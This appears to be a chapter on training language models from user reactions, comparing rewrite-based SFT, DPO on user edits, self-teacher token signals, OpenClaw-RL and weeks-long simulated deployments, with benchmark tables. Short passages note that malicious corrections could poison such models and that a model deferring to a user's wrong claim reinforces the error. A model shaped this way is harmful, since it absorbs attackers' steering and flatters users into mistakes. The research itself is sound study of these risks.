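To keep the direction, a developer can give a model the prompt, the rejected answer and the complaint, and ask for a better answer. SFT then trains the policy to give the new answer to the original prompt, without the complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* cites *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues (2023), as an early method in which a model receives extra guidance, writes an answer and then learns from that answer.

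The rewritten answer might suit the person who complained but not the next person who asks. If the cook replies "It's a fan oven", a good rewrite lowers the temperature. SFT on that rewrite teaches the model to lower it for everyone, including cooks whose ovens have no fan. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints, it judged that only 48% should apply to all users and that the rest reflected one person's wishes, such as a request to make a recipe vegan.

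Liu and colleagues tested whether rewriting was worthwhile. GPT-4o-mini wrote one set of answers using the complaint and another from the prompt alone. A reward model preferred the complaint-based version 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it did not.

They then fine-tuned two older models with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-4 judged the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more detailed questions from WildBench:

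| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on good and bad labels | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| SFT on new answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| SFT on new answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| SFT on answers rewritten to address complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

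Using the content of the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions, but on WildBench it did worse than ignoring the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench prompts already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows such prompts less closely. Much of the improvement over the starting models came from copying GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, since SFT on its answers to random prompts also helped.

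Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to be useful, which they attribute to failures of the automated judges. They selected cases in which an answer written with feedback fixed the problem and an answer written without it did not. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the successful answer only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's answers to real users, and 55% of the time for the inserted errors. It tended to miss errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix unaided, and they found that it favoured changes of style.

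This is a serious problem for evaluating feedback with AI judges, but it cannot explain all of Liu and colleagues' results. The same GPT-4 judge gave the models trained on rewritten answers higher scores on MT-Bench and lower scores on WildBench, which a general bias against such answers would not produce. The evidence from real conversations is also weaker than the evidence from inserted errors. Another model judged whether each answer fixed the problem, and its agreement with a human check was 0.81 for inserted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints.

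### When the user does the rewriting

When a user edits an answer, a model doesn't need to infer the desired change from a complaint. Developers can train on the edit with either SFT or DPO.

SFT and DPO train on different parts of the same edit. When the cook changes "add 32." to "add 32, which gives 356 °F.", SFT trains on the whole edited answer, including the formula, which the cook may have left in only because deleting it was too much trouble. DPO trains only on the text from the comma onwards, because the tokens up to "32" are identical in both versions and cancel out in the loss. This focuses DPO on what the user changed, but Pukdee and colleagues' warning about pairs made from an answer and its edited version applies here.

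The amount of editing is a rough measure of an answer's quality, since correcting "365" to "356" changes only two digits but fixes the most important part of the answer. Text that the user leaves alone is harder to interpret, because the user may have approved it or never read it. Cursor's measure of how much of Composer's code remains is ambiguous for the same reason.

Edits can also improve later answers without any fine-tuning. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) infer the preferences behind a user's edits and use them to generate the next response. Their method, CIPHER, beat the alternatives on two writing-assistant tasks. However, GPT-4 simulated the user, and the team left tests with human users and fine-tuning on edits to future work.

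### The model as its own teacher

The token-by-token method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* keeps the direction without generating a new answer. Its teacher is the same model with the user's reply in view, and the training signal for token yᵢ is

log[π(yᵢ | x, reply, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

Suppose the policy starts its answer to the cook with "Multiply" 60% of the time and "356" 40% of the time. Adding "I just need the number" to the prompt changes those probabilities to 10% and 90%. The signal for "Multiply" is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, so training makes that opening less likely. The later tokens get a much weaker signal, because after "Multiply by 9, divide by" the next token is almost certainly "5" with or without the complaint in the prompt. A reward of −1 would have penalised both "Multiply" and "5".

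In the paper's theoretical analysis, which makes idealised assumptions about users and models, the average signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. Unlike Z(x) in DPO, this term depends on the answer as well as the prompt, so it does not cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared, and the signal is only loosely linked to the reward.

The researchers trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback. These are the scores for the two Qwen models, along with a test on random WildChat conversations:

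| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Instructions (IFEval) | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |

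Most of the gains were small. The exception was Qwen3-4B, which improved by 8 points on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse on hard maths and coding prompts. Selecting conversations with clear feedback helped, but training on random ones did little harm.

The Qwen models' gains are unlikely to have come from imitating the recorded answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote. Ordinary SFT on the same answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. A stricter test would pair each answer with a reply from another conversation and check whether the gains disappear.

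This method handles irrelevant replies well. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27\*4?", the signal was close to zero for every token, because the new question hardly changed which email the model would have written. This meant that nobody had to decide whether the change of subject was a sign of approval.

The method also adapted quickly to individual users. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the answers, which probably made the task easier than adapting to a real person.

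The teacher has no independent way to check what users say. If a cook wrongly insists that 180 °C is 380 °F and the model tends to defer to users, the reply makes "380" more probable, and training reinforces the error. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish helpful replies from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### OpenClaw-RL: using both signals

OpenClaw-RL trains on how a response should change as well as on its judge's verdict. A user's reply may combine a correction with an unrelated question, so the judge first turns the correction into hints of one to three sentences, such as "Give the converted temperature without the method." If the reply contains no useful correction, the system trains on the verdict alone.

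With a hint, the model again acts as its own teacher, but the comparison covers the four tokens to which the policy gave the highest probability at each position, whether or not it wrote them. The system limits each log-ratio to between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by the token's share of the probability. In the cook's example, "Multiply" gets −1 × 0.6 = −0.60 and "356" gets 0.81 × 0.4 = +0.32. Training therefore directly raises the probability of the better opening, even though the answer the cook saw did not contain it.

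Wang and colleagues measured how many sessions an agent needed before its first answer suited the user three times in a row. Comparing four tokens instead of only the written token reduced the average from 31.0 sessions to 10.3. The system also generates three hints and picks the one that changes the model's list of likely tokens least. In a test with a larger model, the agent needed 12.5 sessions with this method, compared with 16.1 with a random hint.

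The main experiment had three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly phrases such as "well done!" The agent was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These are the average numbers of sessions:

| Method | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
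|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals was faster than using either alone. But for a single user it was no faster than the memory systems, which add information to the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. A memory seems easier to inspect and delete than a preference stored in the weights, although it makes every prompt longer.

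An earlier version of the paper differed on which signal matters more. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reported that the combined method raised the student's satisfaction score from 0.17 to 0.76 in eight training steps. Verdicts alone reached 0.25, while hints alone reached 0.72 after 16 steps. The advantage of combining the two signals appears in both versions, so it is more dependable than either version's ranking of them.

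All three preferences were simple enough for a program to check, and the simulated users complained consistently. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious corrections could poison a model that learns from them directly. The method is also simple only for the user, since the set-up for this small agent used eight processors to answer requests, judge replies and train at the same time.

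### When failures become lessons

Most of these experiments last for one round of training or a few dozen sessions. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied models that keep learning from reactions for weeks, using 127 simulated deployments of Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted. Each night the model was fine-tuned on the attempts a judge had accepted, so the judge's mistakes could build up.

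In the first experiments, the 0.6-billion-parameter model bought products in a simulated online shop. Kongsilp compared several judges. One knew the true outcome, and another was the model itself. The others were separate small models that read the user's reaction but never saw the purchase. These are average scores out of 100 on new tasks after 14 days, from a starting level of about 13:

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Simulated user | Score |
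|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | Plain-spoken | 63 |
| The model itself | Plain-spoken | 27 |
| A reader trained on existing satisfaction labels | Plain-spoken | 40 |
| A reader trained by a larger model | Realistic | 23 |
| A reader that first checks for a clear verdict | Realistic | 45 |
| No training | Plain-spoken | 14 |

The realistic users sometimes gave up politely. In one case the agent bought nothing, and the user wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader trained by a larger model gave this reaction its top score, so the failed attempt became a training example. Three of the five deployments with that reader, each trained on one to three such failures, collapsed after the first night and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

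The stricter reader checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result before scoring it. In a test on recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. But it recognised only 59% of genuine acceptances, down from 70%. Four of its five deployments scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but the fifth fell to zero after learning from a single give-up.

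The cautious deployments got worse over a longer period. By day 60, the four that survived had dropped to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more when the judge was given the true outcome. Kongsilp has not established whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline. Testing a deployment whose judge is given the true outcome, but which learns from only two attempts a day, would help to settle this.

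Across 97 of the shop deployments, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14 (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night is better evidence, since all the deployments started at about the same level. Of the 20 that relied on a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never received a lesson.

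The second setting was customer service, where the agent changed bookings and orders in a database that the customer could not see. Customers often thanked the agent sincerely for work it had not done. The strict reader interpreted the thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

Wrong lessons were not the only cause of that fall, because training on true successes also lowered the model's success rate, from 23% to 13%. With three deployments of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often. The model improved on those tasks and got worse at telephone support, which it never practised.

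The models were small, and all the users were simulated. Kongsilp designed the shop's users and built the strict reader after seeing the earlier one fail. Its labelling instructions even included a nearly identical give-up. The shop also tested a narrow skill. The model mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, and a collapse meant that it had stopped buying. A larger model with more varied training might withstand a few bad lessons much better.

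### When a reply is worth training on

A user's clear verdict is useful only if the user can see whether the task succeeded. In the customer-service test, before any learning, the strict reader accepted 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. For airline conversations, it accepted 6% of successful ones and 30% of failed ones, perhaps because the correct response was sometimes to refuse the customer's request. Reading users' reactions more accurately cannot fix this, because the missing information is in the database.

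Even at the retail rates, most of the conversations the reader accepts can be failures if the agent is weak. If the agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 conversations, the reader accepts 50 successes and 54 failures. If it succeeds in 600, the reader accepts 300 successes and 24 failures, so only 7% of those it accepts are failures. This suggests starting with demonstrations or verified outcomes and adding users' reactions once the model usually succeeds.

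Kongsilp recommends ignoring unclear reactions, mixing in verified outcomes and balancing the lessons across skills. Later actions, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, could also reveal failures that the user did not notice at the time. None of the long deployments tested these later signals.

The cook can tell at once whether an answer gives a number or a formula, so "I just need the number" is good evidence about format. But a cook who reads "365 °F" and types "Thanks!" has not checked the conversion, and a calculator would be a more reliable way to test it than the cook's reply.
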